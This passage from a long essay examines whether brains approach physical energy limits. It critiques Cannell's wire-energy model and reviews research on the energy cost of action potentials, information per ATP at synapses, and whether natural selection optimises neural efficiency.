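In a comment on Byrnes's post, Cannell regretted calling the wire energy "fundamental" and wrote that he had meant it only in the narrow sense of a Pareto frontier. A wire that loses its signal energy at every step must use one bit energy per step, and the step length depends on the device. In a computer built from falling dominoes, the step is the distance between dominoes. In a carbon nanotube, electrons can travel perhaps a thousand times further between collisions than in copper, so the energy per nanometre would fall by a similar factor, though signals would be much slower.

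This makes the model much more flexible. With steps of 1 to 40 nanometres (40 is the distance electrons travel between collisions in copper) and bit energies of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, it can give any value from 0.4 to 160 femtojoules per millimetre, a range wide enough to fit most wires.

His remaining evidence was that evolution and engineering had produced wires that use similar amounts of energy. By his figures, the thinnest axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and axons with an insulating sheath of myelin use about 5, similar to on-chip copper and coaxial cable. He argued that two unrelated optimisation processes, working in very different materials, were unlikely to reach the same energy unless they had met a real limit.

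This is a better argument than the one about tiles because it doesn't need a theory of what the limit is. But a chip wire and an axon use similar energies for different reasons. One of Lennie's axons, 0.3 micrometres thick, has a membrane with about a hundred times the capacitance of a chip wire of the same length. Its voltage swings by about 100 millivolts instead of 500, which reduces the energy 25-fold, so the two differences nearly cancel. Some of the similarity does have a common cause, since ion channels and transistors both need a voltage large enough to overcome thermal noise, but that is a constraint on the switches, not the wires.

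The frontier also has to include speed and size. By Cannell's own figures, signals travel about a million times faster in copper than in the fastest axons, and the finest chip wires are thinner than Lennie's axons. If copper uses the same energy while being faster and thinner, then the axon is not on the frontier for energy, speed and size. Cannell could correctly answer that an axon must also grow, repair itself and work in salt water, but that limits the claim to living tissue.

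There is a real physical limit on signalling in living tissue, and it doesn't look like a row of tiles. Bryant and Machta (2022), in *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, calculate the least energy needed to send a bit between two ion channels in a cell membrane surrounded by conducting fluid. Provided the signal doesn't have to travel too far for its frequency, the minimum is

π ln 2 × r² / (σ₁σ₂) × kT per bit

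where r is the distance and σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the sender and receiver. For channels 5 nanometres across and a micrometre apart, this is about 87,000 kT. The tile model gives roughly 4,000 to 40,000 kT for the same distance, so the biological minimum can be higher than Cannell's.

But this minimum grows with the square of the distance, while the tile model's grows linearly. It also falls a hundredfold if sender and receiver are both ten times larger, whereas the tile model's doesn't depend on their size. Bryant and Machta say explicitly that there is no fundamental minimum energy for moving information and that their bounds describe the constraints of life in a watery medium. Their formula assumes a flat membrane, and they warn that the result changes in axons and dendrites once a signal travels further than the fibre's radius. Their work is good evidence that cells have to spend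 a lot of energy on communication, but it gives no reason to expect a similar minimum in metal.

Cannell's own example of the protein kinesin also weakens the case for a common frontier. Kinesin walks along filaments inside cells, pulling small packets of material, and uses about one molecule of ATP every few nanometres. He observed that if a packet held a long piece of DNA, the energy per bit would fall by orders of magnitude, though delivery would be slower. The nanotube has the same tradeoff between speed and energy. A machine that ran at the brain's pace could use much slower wires than a chip can, so a frontier that constrains fast chips is weak evidence of a limit on slow machines.

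The prize organiser's change of mind is modest evidence by itself, since they claimed no expertise. They wrote that they had not realised how far Cannell's views differed from established physics, and that the tile model needed to be stated much more explicitly and peer reviewed. Erdil's view is stronger evidence. He had criticised both sides for overconfidence and had thought the agreement with real wires too close to be chance, though he suspected that dimensional analysis might explain it. He found the coaxial calculation fairly convincing after spxtr worked it through.

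## How efficient is the nerve impulse?

An axon has to renew its signal along its whole length, whereas a metal wire carries a signal that a transistor launches at one end. Each stretch of the axon's membrane lets in sodium as the spike passes, so the energy of a spike depends on how much sodium enters. Until 2009, most neuroscientists thought the amount was about four times more than necessary.

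### Where the energy goes

A spike starts with nearly all the voltage-sensitive channels shut and runs through four steps at each point on the axon:

1. A small rise in voltage opens some sodium channels. Sodium flows in, the voltage rises further and more channels open. The voltage climbs towards about +50 millivolts, the level at which sodium would stop flowing in.
2. The sodium channels inactivate, meaning that part of the protein plugs the pore even though the voltage is still high.
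3. Potassium channels, which respond more slowly, open. Potassium flows out and the voltage falls.
4. The channels return to their resting state, and the pumps restore the ion gradients.

*Metabolic cost as a unifying principle governing neuronal biophysics* (Hasenstaub, Otte and colleagues, 2010) explains that the spike itself runs on energy already stored in the ion gradients. Only the pumps that then remove the sodium use ATP, in proportion to the amount they remove.

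While the voltage is rising, few potassium channels are open, so the sodium that enters is roughly the amount needed to charge the membrane. Energy is wasted as the voltage falls if sodium channels are still open when the potassium channels open. Sodium then flows in while potassium flows out, and the two currents cancel, but the pumps still have to move both ions back. The neuroscientist Michael Häusser likened this to pressing the accelerator and the brake together, according to the journalist Jef Akst in *Neurons don't waste energy*.

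The sodium excess factor measures the waste:

sodium excess factor = Q ÷ (C × ΔV)

Q is the sodium charge that enters during the spike, C is the capacitance of the membrane and ΔV is the height of the spike. A factor of 1 means every ion helped to raise the voltage. A factor of 4 means three quarters of the ATP is used to reverse currents that cancelled each other. Some researchers report the reciprocal as a percentage efficiency. Others report the entry ratio, which is the total sodium entry divided by the amount that entered before the peak, and is usually similar to the factor.

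### The squid's factor of four

The factor of 4 came from the squid giant axon, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to work out how spikes happen. Hodgkin later calculated that the sodium and potassium currents overlap so much at 18 °C that only about a quarter of the sodium is useful. Attwell and Laughlin used that figure in their energy budget because nobody had measured the currents in the fine axons of the cortex, as Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010) recount in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*.

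Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, tested the figure on a mammal. They recorded the voltage of a spike in a rat's mossy fibre, a thin axon in the hippocampus that has no myelin. They then replayed the spike to a tiny patch of membrane pulled from the fibre and measured the sodium and potassium that crossed it. The sodium current had almost finished before the potassium current began, and the total sodium was only 1.3 times the minimum.

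Alle warned at the time that the team had studied only one kind of axon, which might be an exception. Häusser wanted a direct measurement of ATP use, which the team had inferred from the currents. Carter and Bean (2009) soon eased Alle's concern, at least for some cells. In *Sodium entry during action potentials of mammalian central neurons*, they reported that mouse cortical pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, take in only about 25% more sodium than an impulse requires at 37 °C.

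Some models still use the old factor of four. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* (2024) applies it to the minimum and gets 500 million ATP per spike for each neuron. A factor of 1.25 would give about 160 million.

### How an axon avoids the overlap

The sodium channels have to shut quickly. Schmidt-Hieber and Bischofberger compared membrane patches from the first 35 micrometres of mossy fibres in adult mice with patches from the same neurons' cell bodies (*Fast Sodium Channel Gating Supports Localized and Efficient Axonal Action Potential Initiation*, 2010). The channels in the axon opened and inactivated up to twice as fast. At −40 millivolts, opening took about 93 microseconds in the axon and 183 in the cell body.

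They put these measurements into a computer model, which gave a sodium excess factor of 1.24. When they varied the speed of inactivation, the lowest factor they found was 1.21, less than 3% below the value for the real channels. Slower inactivation wasted sodium because the channels stayed open too long. Making it more than about 1.5 times faster also wasted sodium, because the channels recovered too early and began to let sodium in again.

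Fast-spiking neurons, inhibitory cells that can fire more than a hundred times a second, seemed likely to be less efficient. Their spikes are very brief, and ending a spike quickly takes a strong potassium current, which ought to overlap with the sodium current. Carter and Bean found that these cells were indeed less efficient, because their sodium channels had not fully inactivated when the voltage fell. But they recorded from cell bodies, and more than 95% of a fast-spiking cell's sodium channels are in its axon.

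Peter Jonas's group therefore repeated the replay experiment on the axons (Hu, Roth and colleagues, 2018, *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating*). The spikes lasted only 0.29 milliseconds at half their height. The median entry ratio across 34 recordings was 1.6, and comparing the sodium with the membrane's capacitance gave 1.46. The sodium current dies away within about a tenth of a millisecond, and the potassium current starts about 0.12 milliseconds after it. The ratio was lower in mature animals than in young ones.

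They also simulated axons in which the speed of inactivation and the strength of the potassium current varied from about a third to three times the real values. The entry ratio ranged from 1.2 to 4.8. Fast inactivation with a weak potassium current and slow inactivation with a strong one both produced short spikes, but only the first combination, which the real axon uses, saved energy.

Fast-spiking cells make up 3 to 5% of neurons, but they fire perhaps twenty times as often as pyramidal cells. Hu and colleagues conclude that these cells account for 14 to 25% of the energy spent on spikes, and that the squid's factor would raise this to 35 to 62%. Those percentages seem to be the fast-spiking cells' energy use relative to that of the pyramidal cells alone. The same inputs give shares of the total of roughly 12 to 20% and 26 to 39%. The conclusion still holds, since the squid's factor would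 about double the share.

A higher maximum firing rate does take more energy, though. Hasenstaub and colleagues used the poison tetrodotoxin to block the sodium channels of fast-spiking cortical neurons. A computer then injected the current that simulated channels would have passed, so the researchers could vary the channels' behavior. Faster inactivation reduced the energy per spike and hardly affected how fast the cells could fire. More sodium channels let the cells fire faster but used more energy. In their model, doubling a cell's maximum rate from 100 to 200 spikes a second takes about twice the energy per spike if the cell uses faster potassium channels, and 20 times if it only adds sodium channels.

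Kamiya (2026), in *Exploring energy-efficiency of axonal spikes using models of hippocampal mossy fiber*, modelled trains of spikes in mossy fibres and found that the overlap between sodium and potassium currents shrinks as the train goes on. The potassium channels gradually inactivate, so their current starts later with each spike. The effect disappeared when the model used potassium channels that do not inactivate. This fits Hu and colleagues' earlier finding that their entry ratio fell slightly during repeated firing.

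### Cells that waste more

Some neurons are less efficient. Sengupta and colleagues computed the sodium load of spikes in models of seven neurons. They then used a search program to adjust the number and speed of the channels in six of the models and find the lowest load for a spike of the same height. The table converts their results into sodium excess factors.

| Neuron | Spike height (millivolts) | Sodium excess factor | After the search |
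|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon at 6.3 °C | 98 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Crab leg motor neuron | 106 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Honeybee Kenyon cell | 61 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mouse fast-spiking cortical neuron | 129 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Rat hippocampal interneuron | 56 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Rat cerebellar granule cell | 69 | 1.0 | not tried |
| Mouse thalamic relay neuron | 65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These models treat the neuron as a single patch of membrane with no branches, which leaves out much of what a real spike does. They still show that a spike's shape is a poor guide to how much energy it uses. Sengupta and colleagues simulated two spikes of nearly the same height and width, but 76% more sodium entered the cell during one than during the other. Estimating the energy therefore requires measuring the currents, or at least modeling them.

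Some of the overlap between sodium and potassium currents is useful. The squid uses its giant axon to escape from predators, and having more sodium channels makes the spike travel faster. According to earlier modelling that Sengupta and colleagues cite, the real axon is close to the combination of thickness and channel density that uses the least energy for its speed. Some overlap may also be useful in fast-spiking cells, because sodium channels that have not inactivated are ready for the next spike.

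The energy a spike uses also depends on the neuron's branches. Hallermann, De Kock and colleagues studied the large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the rat cortex in *State and location dependence of action potential metabolic cost in cortical pyramidal neurons* (2012). BioNumbers lists their estimate as 480 to 800 million ATP per spike, about 90% of it for the spread of the spike into the axon and dendrites. Hu and colleagues estimate 107 million ATP per spike for the interneurons they studied, and quote an entry ratio of 1.8 to 2.3 for the layer 5 axons. Some of the difference comes from the dendrites, which take in about 30% of the sodium in the layer 5 cells and 3.4% in the interneurons.

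Two modelling studies suggest further reasons why large, branching cells use more energy. In *Dendritic Properties Control Energy Efficiency of Action Potentials in Cortical Pyramidal Cells* (2017), current drains from the cell body into the dendrites while the voltage is rising, so extra sodium must enter to compensate. This loss is separate from the one caused by overlapping sodium and potassium currents. *The energy cost of action potential propagation in dopamine neurons* (2013) found that this overlap is greater in the far branches of an axon than near the cell body, and that neurons with more levels of branching were less efficient.

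Human neurons may also differ from those of rodents. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* (2023) reports that sodium channels in human pyramidal cells inactivate more slowly and less completely than in mice, while the potassium channels open faster. If the models above are right, both differences should increase the overlap. This is an inference from channel properties, not a measurement of energy use, but it is a reason to be careful about applying a rodent figure of 1.25 to people.

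The uncertainty matters only moderately for the brain as a whole. In Howarth and colleagues' energy budget for the rat cortex, a factor of 2 instead of 1.24 would raise spikes' share of energy use from 16% to nearly a quarter. Removing all the overlap would save only 3% of the cortex's energy. Other parts of the brain can have even less to gain. *Differential energetic profile of signal processing in central vestibular neurons* (2024) estimates that neurons which process signals from the balance organs use 3 to 5 billion ATP a second to maintain their resting potential and 0.5 to 1 billion to fire spikes.

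### Warmth

Low temperature causes much of the energy waste in the squid's nerve impulse. When Sengupta and colleagues warmed their squid model from 6.3 to 18 °C, the sodium excess factor fell from 11.2 to 3.85. Channels work faster at higher temperatures, so the sodium channels shut sooner and the sodium and potassium currents overlap for less time. Yu, Hill and McCormick (2012), in *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials*, conclude that a warm body largely explains why mammalian spikes are more efficient than those of invertebrates.

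Warmth probably explains only part of the difference. Sengupta and colleagues based their mammalian models on recordings made at room temperature, and three of the models were still more than 70% efficient. Schmidt-Hieber and Bischofberger got similar results at room and body temperature, so the properties of the channels themselves must also matter. Yu and colleagues also found that warming makes neurons fire more often, which offsets some of the energy saved on each spike.

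### The cheapest possible spike

All these studies assume the height of the spike, and most assume its shape too. Stemmler, Sengupta and colleagues (2011), in *Energetically Optimal Action Potentials*, fixed only the height and looked for the shape that would need the least sodium. They found that it was a spike with very strong currents that switch on and off abruptly. Neurons produce roughly this kind of spike, whereas a heartbeat's electrical signal has a long plateau.

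They reached the cheapest spike by adding features to a simple model and searching for the best settings each time. The sodium load is in nanocoulombs per square centimetre of membrane:

- With sodium and potassium channels that never inactivate, the load is 1,200, because the two currents run against each other throughout.
- With no voltage-controlled potassium channels at all, and a strong constant leak to bring the voltage down, it is 520.
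- Sodium channels that inactivate bring it to 239.
- Letting the speed of the channels depend on the voltage brings it to 169 or 189 (the paper gives both).
- Potassium channels with several gates, all of which must open before any current flows, bring it to 156. The gates delay the potassium current until the sodium current is over.

The last model has the same features that Hodgkin and Huxley found in the squid. A neuron could fire without most of them, so they plausibly exist to save energy.

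Stemmler and colleagues also point out that the capacitance does not always set the minimum sodium an impulse needs. A neuron receiving heavy synaptic input has many open channels, so its membrane leaks. Replacing the leaked charge can then take more sodium than charging the membrane does. A sodium excess factor based on the capacitance alone will make such a cell's channels look less efficient than they are.

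### One millimetre of axon

The size of the minimum is easiest to see in a short piece of axon, such as an unmyelinated one 0.2 micrometres wide and 1 millimetre long.

1. Its surface area is π × 0.2 micrometres × 1 millimetre, or 6.3 × 10^-6 square centimetres. At one microfarad per square centimetre, its capacitance is 6.3 × 10^-12 farads.
2. Raising the voltage by 0.1 volts takes 6.3 × 10^-13 coulombs of charge, which is 3.9 million sodium ions.
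3. Pumping those ions out takes a third as many molecules of ATP, or 1.3 million.
4. At 20 kT each, that is 1.1 × 10^-13 joules, or 110 femtojoules.

Sengupta and colleagues give a minimum of 2.36 × 10^8 sodium ions for an impulse to travel along 4 centimetres of axon 0.3 micrometres wide, and the same steps reproduce that number. For an axon without myelin, the rule of thumb is about 560 femtojoules per impulse per millimetre of length for each micrometre of width.

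This is the theoretical minimum in the literature on spikes, and a sodium excess factor of 1.3 would raise it to about 145 femtojoules. The minimum is itself 38 million times kT ln 2. Citing the factor of 1.3 as evidence that the brain is near a physical limit assumes that the laws of physics fix the membrane, its width and the 100 millivolts.

Each of those could be smaller in principle. The energy falls in proportion to the width of the axon, so an axon half as wide would use half as much. Without myelin, though, it would also carry spikes roughly 30% more slowly, and thin axons are already slow. In Schmidt-Hieber and Bischofberger's model, a spike travels along a mossy fibre at about 0.25 metres per second, or 4 milliseconds per millimetre.

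Thin axons are also noisy. A single open sodium channel passes roughly 10,000 ions in a millisecond, while a micrometre of the axon above needs only 3,900 to change its voltage by 100 millivolts. A few channels opening by chance can therefore start a spontaneous spike, and the risk grows as the axon gets thinner. Warmth also reduces this risk, because channels stay open for less time. Sodium builds up faster in thin axons as well. Each spike raises the sodium concentration in this axon by at least 0.2 millimolar, against a normal level of around 10, and the rise would be twice as large at half the width.

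Myelin lowers the capacitance instead. The wrapped stretches of an axon store very little charge, so the spike spreads through them passively and sodium needs to enter only at the gaps. But myelin takes up space, and because it blocks ions, the axon must stay bare where the spike starts and wherever it forms a synapse. That rules out wrapping much of the cortex's local wiring, where an axon may contact other cells every few micrometres.

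A smaller voltage would save less than an engineer might expect. The pump spends about 6.7 kT, or 0.18 electronvolts, on each sodium ion however small the spike is, so

energy = C × ΔV × 0.18 volts

Halving the height of a spike halves its energy, whereas halving the voltage on a chip's wire quarters the wire's energy. Spike heights range from 56 to 129 millivolts across the seven neurons in the table, so the minimum energy varies by a factor of 2.3. Sengupta and colleagues had to fix the height because their search program would otherwise have shrunk the spike to nothing.

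The 100-millivolt spike is much larger than thermal noise in the membrane requires. In the millimetre of axon above, heat produces a random voltage of about 0.03 millivolts, thousands of times smaller than the spike. But the channels need a large voltage change to open. Schmidt-Hieber and Bischofberger measured sodium channels in an axon going from 1% to 99% open over about 59 millivolts. The channels can't be much more sensitive without carrying more electric charge in their moving parts. The spike also has to reliably set off a spike in the next stretch of axon and open the channels that trigger the release of transmitter at the far end.

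## Do brains get as much information as they can per joule?

A neuron whose spikes waste no sodium can still waste energy by firing more often than it must to convey its message. So neuroscientists also rate neurons by bits per joule, the information a cell conveys divided by the energy it uses. Information here means the average reduction in a receiver's uncertainty. Most papers measure the energy in ATP molecules instead of joules. Judged by information per unit of energy, the brain may save energy because cortical neurons are silent most of the time and synapses often release nothing when a spike arrives, though both look like faults.

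### Why a quiet neuron can be efficient

Levy and Baxter's *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996) showed that the code with the largest capacity is generally not the best one once energy counts. A small example shows why. Divide time into intervals of 2.5 milliseconds, roughly the shortest gap between two spikes, and let a neuron fire in each interval with probability s. The most information that an interval can carry is

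H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

This peaks at one bit when s is one half, which means 200 spikes a second. Now suppose that staying ready uses one unit of energy per interval, and that each spike uses r more. The neuron then conveys

H(s) / (1 + rs)

bits per unit of energy, and this is greatest when s = (1 − s)^(1 + r).

| Energy of a spike, r | Best chance of a spike per interval | Spikes a second | Bits per joule, compared with 200 spikes a second |
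|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 200 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 62 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 0.033 | 13 | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.0052 | 2 | 3.8 times |

Rare spikes carry more information because they are more surprising. At 200 spikes a second each carries 2 bits, and at 4 a second each carries about 8. But a neuron that uses a lot of energy just to stay ready should fire more often, to spread that energy over more bits. Raising this fixed energy use tenfold lowers r, the ratio of a spike's energy to the fixed energy, from 1,000 to 100, and the most efficient rate rises from 2 spikes a second to 13.

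*Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* cites an average of about 4 spikes a second as a sign that neurons maximise bits per joule. In this example, that rate is best if r is about 460.

Lennie's figures for the human cortex fit less well. Dividing his 2.4 billion ATP per spike by the cortex's other energy use, about 6 million ATP per neuron in each interval, gives an r of nearly 400 and a best rate of 4 to 5 spikes a second. Counting only the resting potential as fixed energy use gives a best rate of a little over 2. Lennie's actual average is 0.16, about 15 to 30 times lower, and a neuron firing that slowly would get between a quarter and a half of the best possible bits per joule. The formula is crude, but it doesn't support the idea that the human cortex sits at this optimum.

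Levy and Baxter also assumed that neurons have no noise. *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* notes that realistic noise makes the problem much harder to solve mathematically. *Metabolically efficient information processing* (2001) reports that noise strongly changes the best code. Treves and Panzeri (1999) doubted that a noise-free optimum has any particular value for noisy neurons, and pointed out that somewhat different assumptions lead to different optima.

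### Communication and computation

Levy and Calvert's audit of the human cortex divides its ATP use between computation, in which a neuron adds up its inputs, and communication, which covers spikes and transmitter release. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a later estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation, up from just over 20 times in Levy and Calvert's 2020 paper. If communication still takes about 4 watts, as the 2020 figures imply, computation takes roughly 0.1 watts. Levy and Calvert's figure of 10^8 times the physical minimum applies only to this small share used for computation.

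The ratio between the energy used for computation and for communication depends heavily on how the two are defined. If all the currents in receiving cells count as computation, then in a budget like that of Howarth and colleagues, computation uses more energy than communication.

The ratio has also been used in the debate over which kind of sparse code saves the most energy. If only spikes used energy, a message could be spread across many neurons that each fire a little. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* argues that energy-intensive communication favours a few neurons firing vigorously, since each active neuron must send enough bits to justify the energy it uses. This is a good argument if much of that energy goes to involving a neuron at all, however little it fires, but it is weaker if the energy is used spike by spike, because the total number of spikes would still matter most.

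Chips also use more energy for communication than for computation, and the gap is wider than in brains. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

### What a bit costs in a fly's eye

Researchers can record the voltage of a cell in a fly's retina, calculate how much information it carries about a flickering light, and estimate from the ion currents how much ATP the cell uses. Measurements on blowflies published in 1998 gave about 10^4 ATP per bit at a chemical synapse. Photoreceptors, the interneurons they feed and spiking neurons need 10^6 to 10^7 ATP per bit, which is 30 million to 300 million times the Landauer bound.

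These measurements probably explain the two conflicting blowfly figures in *Brain activity and cognition*. Its 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit is about 600,000 ATP, close to the figure for whole cells, while its 10^4 ATP is the figure for a synapse.

A synapse that carries few bits can use less energy per bit because each extra bit takes about four times as many packets of transmitter, just as it takes four times as many charge carriers in Cannell's formula. Several weak pathways that carry different information therefore carry more bits per joule than one strong pathway.

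Fixed energy use again has the opposite effect. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* compares four species and finds that a photoreceptor in the dark uses energy at about 20% of its maximum rate, so each bit takes less energy as the light brightens and the cell conveys more information. Schreiber (2002) modelled a population of ion channels and found that the most efficient design depends on the inputs and on how the energy used for signalling compares with the energy needed to build the system and keep it ready.

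The energy a single cell uses per bit also varies. In the spiking model in *Consequences of Converting Graded to Action Potentials upon Neural Information Coding*, it ranges from 1.2 million to 26 million ATP molecules, depending on the stimulus.

### Why synapses might do well to fail

At a single release site, failing to release neurotransmitter on some spikes doesn't save energy per bit. BioNumbers' *Information speed arriving at- and transmitted from- synapse* quotes a calculation by Harris, Jolivet and Attwell (2012) for an axon that fires 4 times a second and so delivers 32 bits a second. If each spike releases a packet of neurotransmitter with probability 0.25, the synapse passes on 6.8 of those bits at about 24,000 ATP per bit, which Harris and colleagues call similar to Laughlin and colleagues' 1998 estimate. If every spike releases a packet, the synapse passes on all 32 bits at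 20,500 ATP per bit.

The answer changes when one axon makes several contacts with the same cell. Suppose the axon has ten release sites, and the receiving cell registers only whether at least one packet arrived. Each packet uses 164,000 ATP. The axonal spike also uses energy, whether or not a packet is released. Lennie's figure for the spike, divided among the axon's 17,500 synapses, is about 14,000 ATP per site.

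| Release probability at each site | Bits passed on per spike | ATP per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 65,000 |
| 0.3 | 7.7 | 82,000 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 220,000 |

Reliable release wastes energy by delivering ten packets of neurotransmitter when one would be enough, while very rare release wastes it because most spikes travel along the axon without releasing any. In this rough calculation, the most energy-efficient release probability is about 0.13.

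Harris, Jolivet and Attwell predicted that the best release probability falls as the number of contacts rises, and recordings from cortex and hippocampus show this pattern. According to BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse*, the average probability is about 0.7 for connections with one site, 0.25 to 0.4 for four sites and 0.1 for about ten.

This is probably the best evidence that unreliable synapses save energy, though another explanation also fits. The chance that at least one packet gets through is 70% with one site, 68 to 87% with four and 65% with ten. Cells would produce the same pattern if they kept each connection roughly 70% reliable, without maximizing bits per joule. The single-site connections also fail more often than the calculated optimum.

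### How strong should a synapse be?

*Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* tests the strength of the connection that carries signals from the eye to the thalamus, on their way to the cortex. The experimenters stimulated nerve fibres in slices of rat brain with spike trains that retinal cells had produced in response to natural scenes. They recorded the resulting conductance in the receiving neuron, then used a computer to inject scaled-up or scaled-down copies of it.

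The incoming spike train carried 94 bits a second. The receiving neuron fired in response to only about a fifth of the spikes and passed on 18 bits a second. A stronger synapse could have passed on four times as much, but the bits per ATP fell by more than half when conductance was 12 times its natural value. Bits per ATP peaked at the natural strength in six of the ten cells, between half and three times that strength in three more, and at nine times in the last.

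Efficiency falls slowly as synapses get stronger than the optimum. In the averaged data that Stone reproduces, a synapse three times stronger than normal has 73% of the peak efficiency, while one at three quarters of normal strength has 65%. The experimenters had also cut off input from the cortex and blocked inhibition, but they found that leaving inhibition intact made little difference.

Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, repeated the test at the next step in the pathway, where each input from the thalamus has only a weak effect on the cortical cell. Bits per ATP again seemed highest near the synapses' natural strength. They tested only six cells, with some strengths tested on just three, and did not claim that the peak was exactly there. When they removed inhibition from their computer model, the most efficient strength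 dropped to slightly below the natural one.

Stone's model predicts how efficiency declines as synapses move away from their natural strength, and it explains 77% of the variation in the first experiment without fitting any parameters. But he set its one constant so that efficiency peaks at the natural strength, so the model can't be used to test whether synapses are optimal.

Recent work considers the noise of synapses as well as their strength. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* explores whether a trade-off between performance and energy explains why many synapses are unreliable while some hardly ever fail. In *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026) analyzed five published sets of recordings from before and after synapses changed strength, and found that the synapses were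 close to the minimum energy that their model allows for their strength and variability. In this model precision rises with the fifth power of energy, so doubling the energy makes a synapse 32 times more precise.

Malkin and colleagues inferred energy use in arbitrary units from the responses themselves, rather than measuring it. They chose the energy terms partly by how close these put the synapses to the boundary, so the closeness is partly a result of that choice. As better evidence, they predicted how variable each synapse would be after it changed and checked the predictions against data held back from the fit. Their model's predictions were more accurate than those of a model with a fixed energy budget and one in which variance grows with strength.

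### Mice on short rations

If neurons save energy by tolerating noise, those of an underfed animal might tolerate more of it. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) limited the food of male mice for two to three weeks until they weighed 15% less. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording so that immediate hunger would not affect the results.

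Neurons in the visual cortex used 29% less ATP on excitatory synaptic currents, because the receptor channels passed less current. They still fired at the same rate because their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the level that triggers a spike, and their membranes had become 22% more resistant, so a given current changed the voltage more. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cortex was using energy more slowly.

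The savings made the neurons less precise. Random fluctuations now pushed them over the threshold more easily, and they responded to a 32% wider range of line orientations. The researchers could still use the activity of many neurons to tell an outdoor scene from a home cage, but they were worse at telling apart scenes from the same place. In a water maze, the mice had to choose between two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The underfed mice did as well as the others when the patterns' orientations differed by 10 degrees and worse when they differed by 7.5. At 5 degrees there was no clear difference between the groups.

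Ten days of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the neurons' precision. This suggests the cortex was responding to a signal about the body's energy reserves rather than simply running out of fuel. The follow-up *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* examines whether females respond the same way, and its title suggests they don't.

The experiment makes it less likely that the cortex always runs at a fixed maximum of bits per joule. If it did, we would not expect it to change when food is short, unless the relative costs changed too. A trade-off between precision and energy, with energy counting for more when reserves are low, explains the result more easily. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* describes a similar effect in a model network, which can adapt to scarce energy by weakening its synapses.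 However, Padamsey and colleagues did not measure bits per ATP, so their results don't show whether food shortage made the cortex more or less efficient by that measure.

### Choosing what to maximise

The optimal release probability depends almost completely on which quantity is maximised and which energy uses are counted. Maximising bits per ATP gives a probability of 1 at a single site and about 0.1 at ten. In the model of *Short-term synaptic depression can increase the rate of information transfer*, the probability hardly affects bits per unit of energy, provided that delayed release changes in proportion. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* finds that information rates stay near the maximum over about four orders of magnitude of the release probability per packet. If so many settings are nearly as good, finding a synapse at one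 of them is weak evidence of optimisation.

Savtchenko, Sylantyev and Rusakov (2013), in *Central synapses release a resource-efficient amount of glutamate*, used another measure, the current produced by each molecule of glutamate, and found that two kinds of rat synapse maximise it. A synapse could maximise several such measures, but a researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that it maximises.

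Some synapses fall well short of their calculated optimum. In *High probability neurotransmitter release sites represent an energy efficient design* (2016), Lu, Chouhan and colleagues studied two motor neurons that drive the same muscle fibre in fruit-fly larvae, and measured efficiency as glutamate molecules released per ATP. Release depends steeply on how much calcium enters, and the cell must pump the calcium out again, so the energy used per packet falls as release becomes more likely, until it is close to certain. They calculated that efficiency peaks at a release probability of about 0.75. The actual probabilities were 0.33 and 0.11, and the more reliable terminal released twice as much glutamate per ATP.

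Lu and colleagues think endurance explains the shortfall. When both terminals received 10 spikes a second, the reliable terminal's response fell by 38% within about a second and the other's by 8%. In a crawling larva, the less efficient terminal would release about ten times as much glutamate per second. They also estimate that nerve terminals use only about 1% of the energy at this junction, so a more efficient terminal would save the animal very little energy.

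All these calculations vary how often a neuron fires, how many packets it releases or how much current a packet causes, but they keep the cell's main parts, so the signal is still an ion flow that pumps must reverse. Even the best single-site figure, 20,500 ATP per bit, is about 600,000 times the Landauer bound. Storage is no closer to the bound. *Cooperativity, information gain, and energy cost during early LTP in dendritic spines* (2024) calculates that storing a bit by strengthening synapses takes about 10^7 kT in the best case, which occurs when only a small fraction of the synapses on a dendrite are active.

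## Would natural selection have found the physical optimum?

Neuroscientists who test whether firing rates and synapses are efficient usually take the neuron's parts as given. Cannell has a more general reason to think the parts themselves are good. He argued in LessWrong comments that evolution is fast and efficient, and that it produced near-optimal molecular machinery early on, then slowly built larger structures from it. He now assumes by default that the brain is efficient and thinks critics need evidence to show otherwise.

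His reasoning has three premises:

1. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which animals have to find as food.
2. Natural selection has therefore favoured brains that use less energy, strongly and for a very long time.
3. Strong, lasting selection on a measurable quantity brings it close to its limit.

If all three are true, the brain should be near the limit. The first is safe to assume and the second is mostly right, but the third is true only for some limits.

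### What a brain costs its owner

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. *Brain Efficiency* notes that it is three times larger than expected for a primate of our size. An animal with a large brain has to feed it even in bad seasons, so a mutation that ran the same brain on less food should spread.

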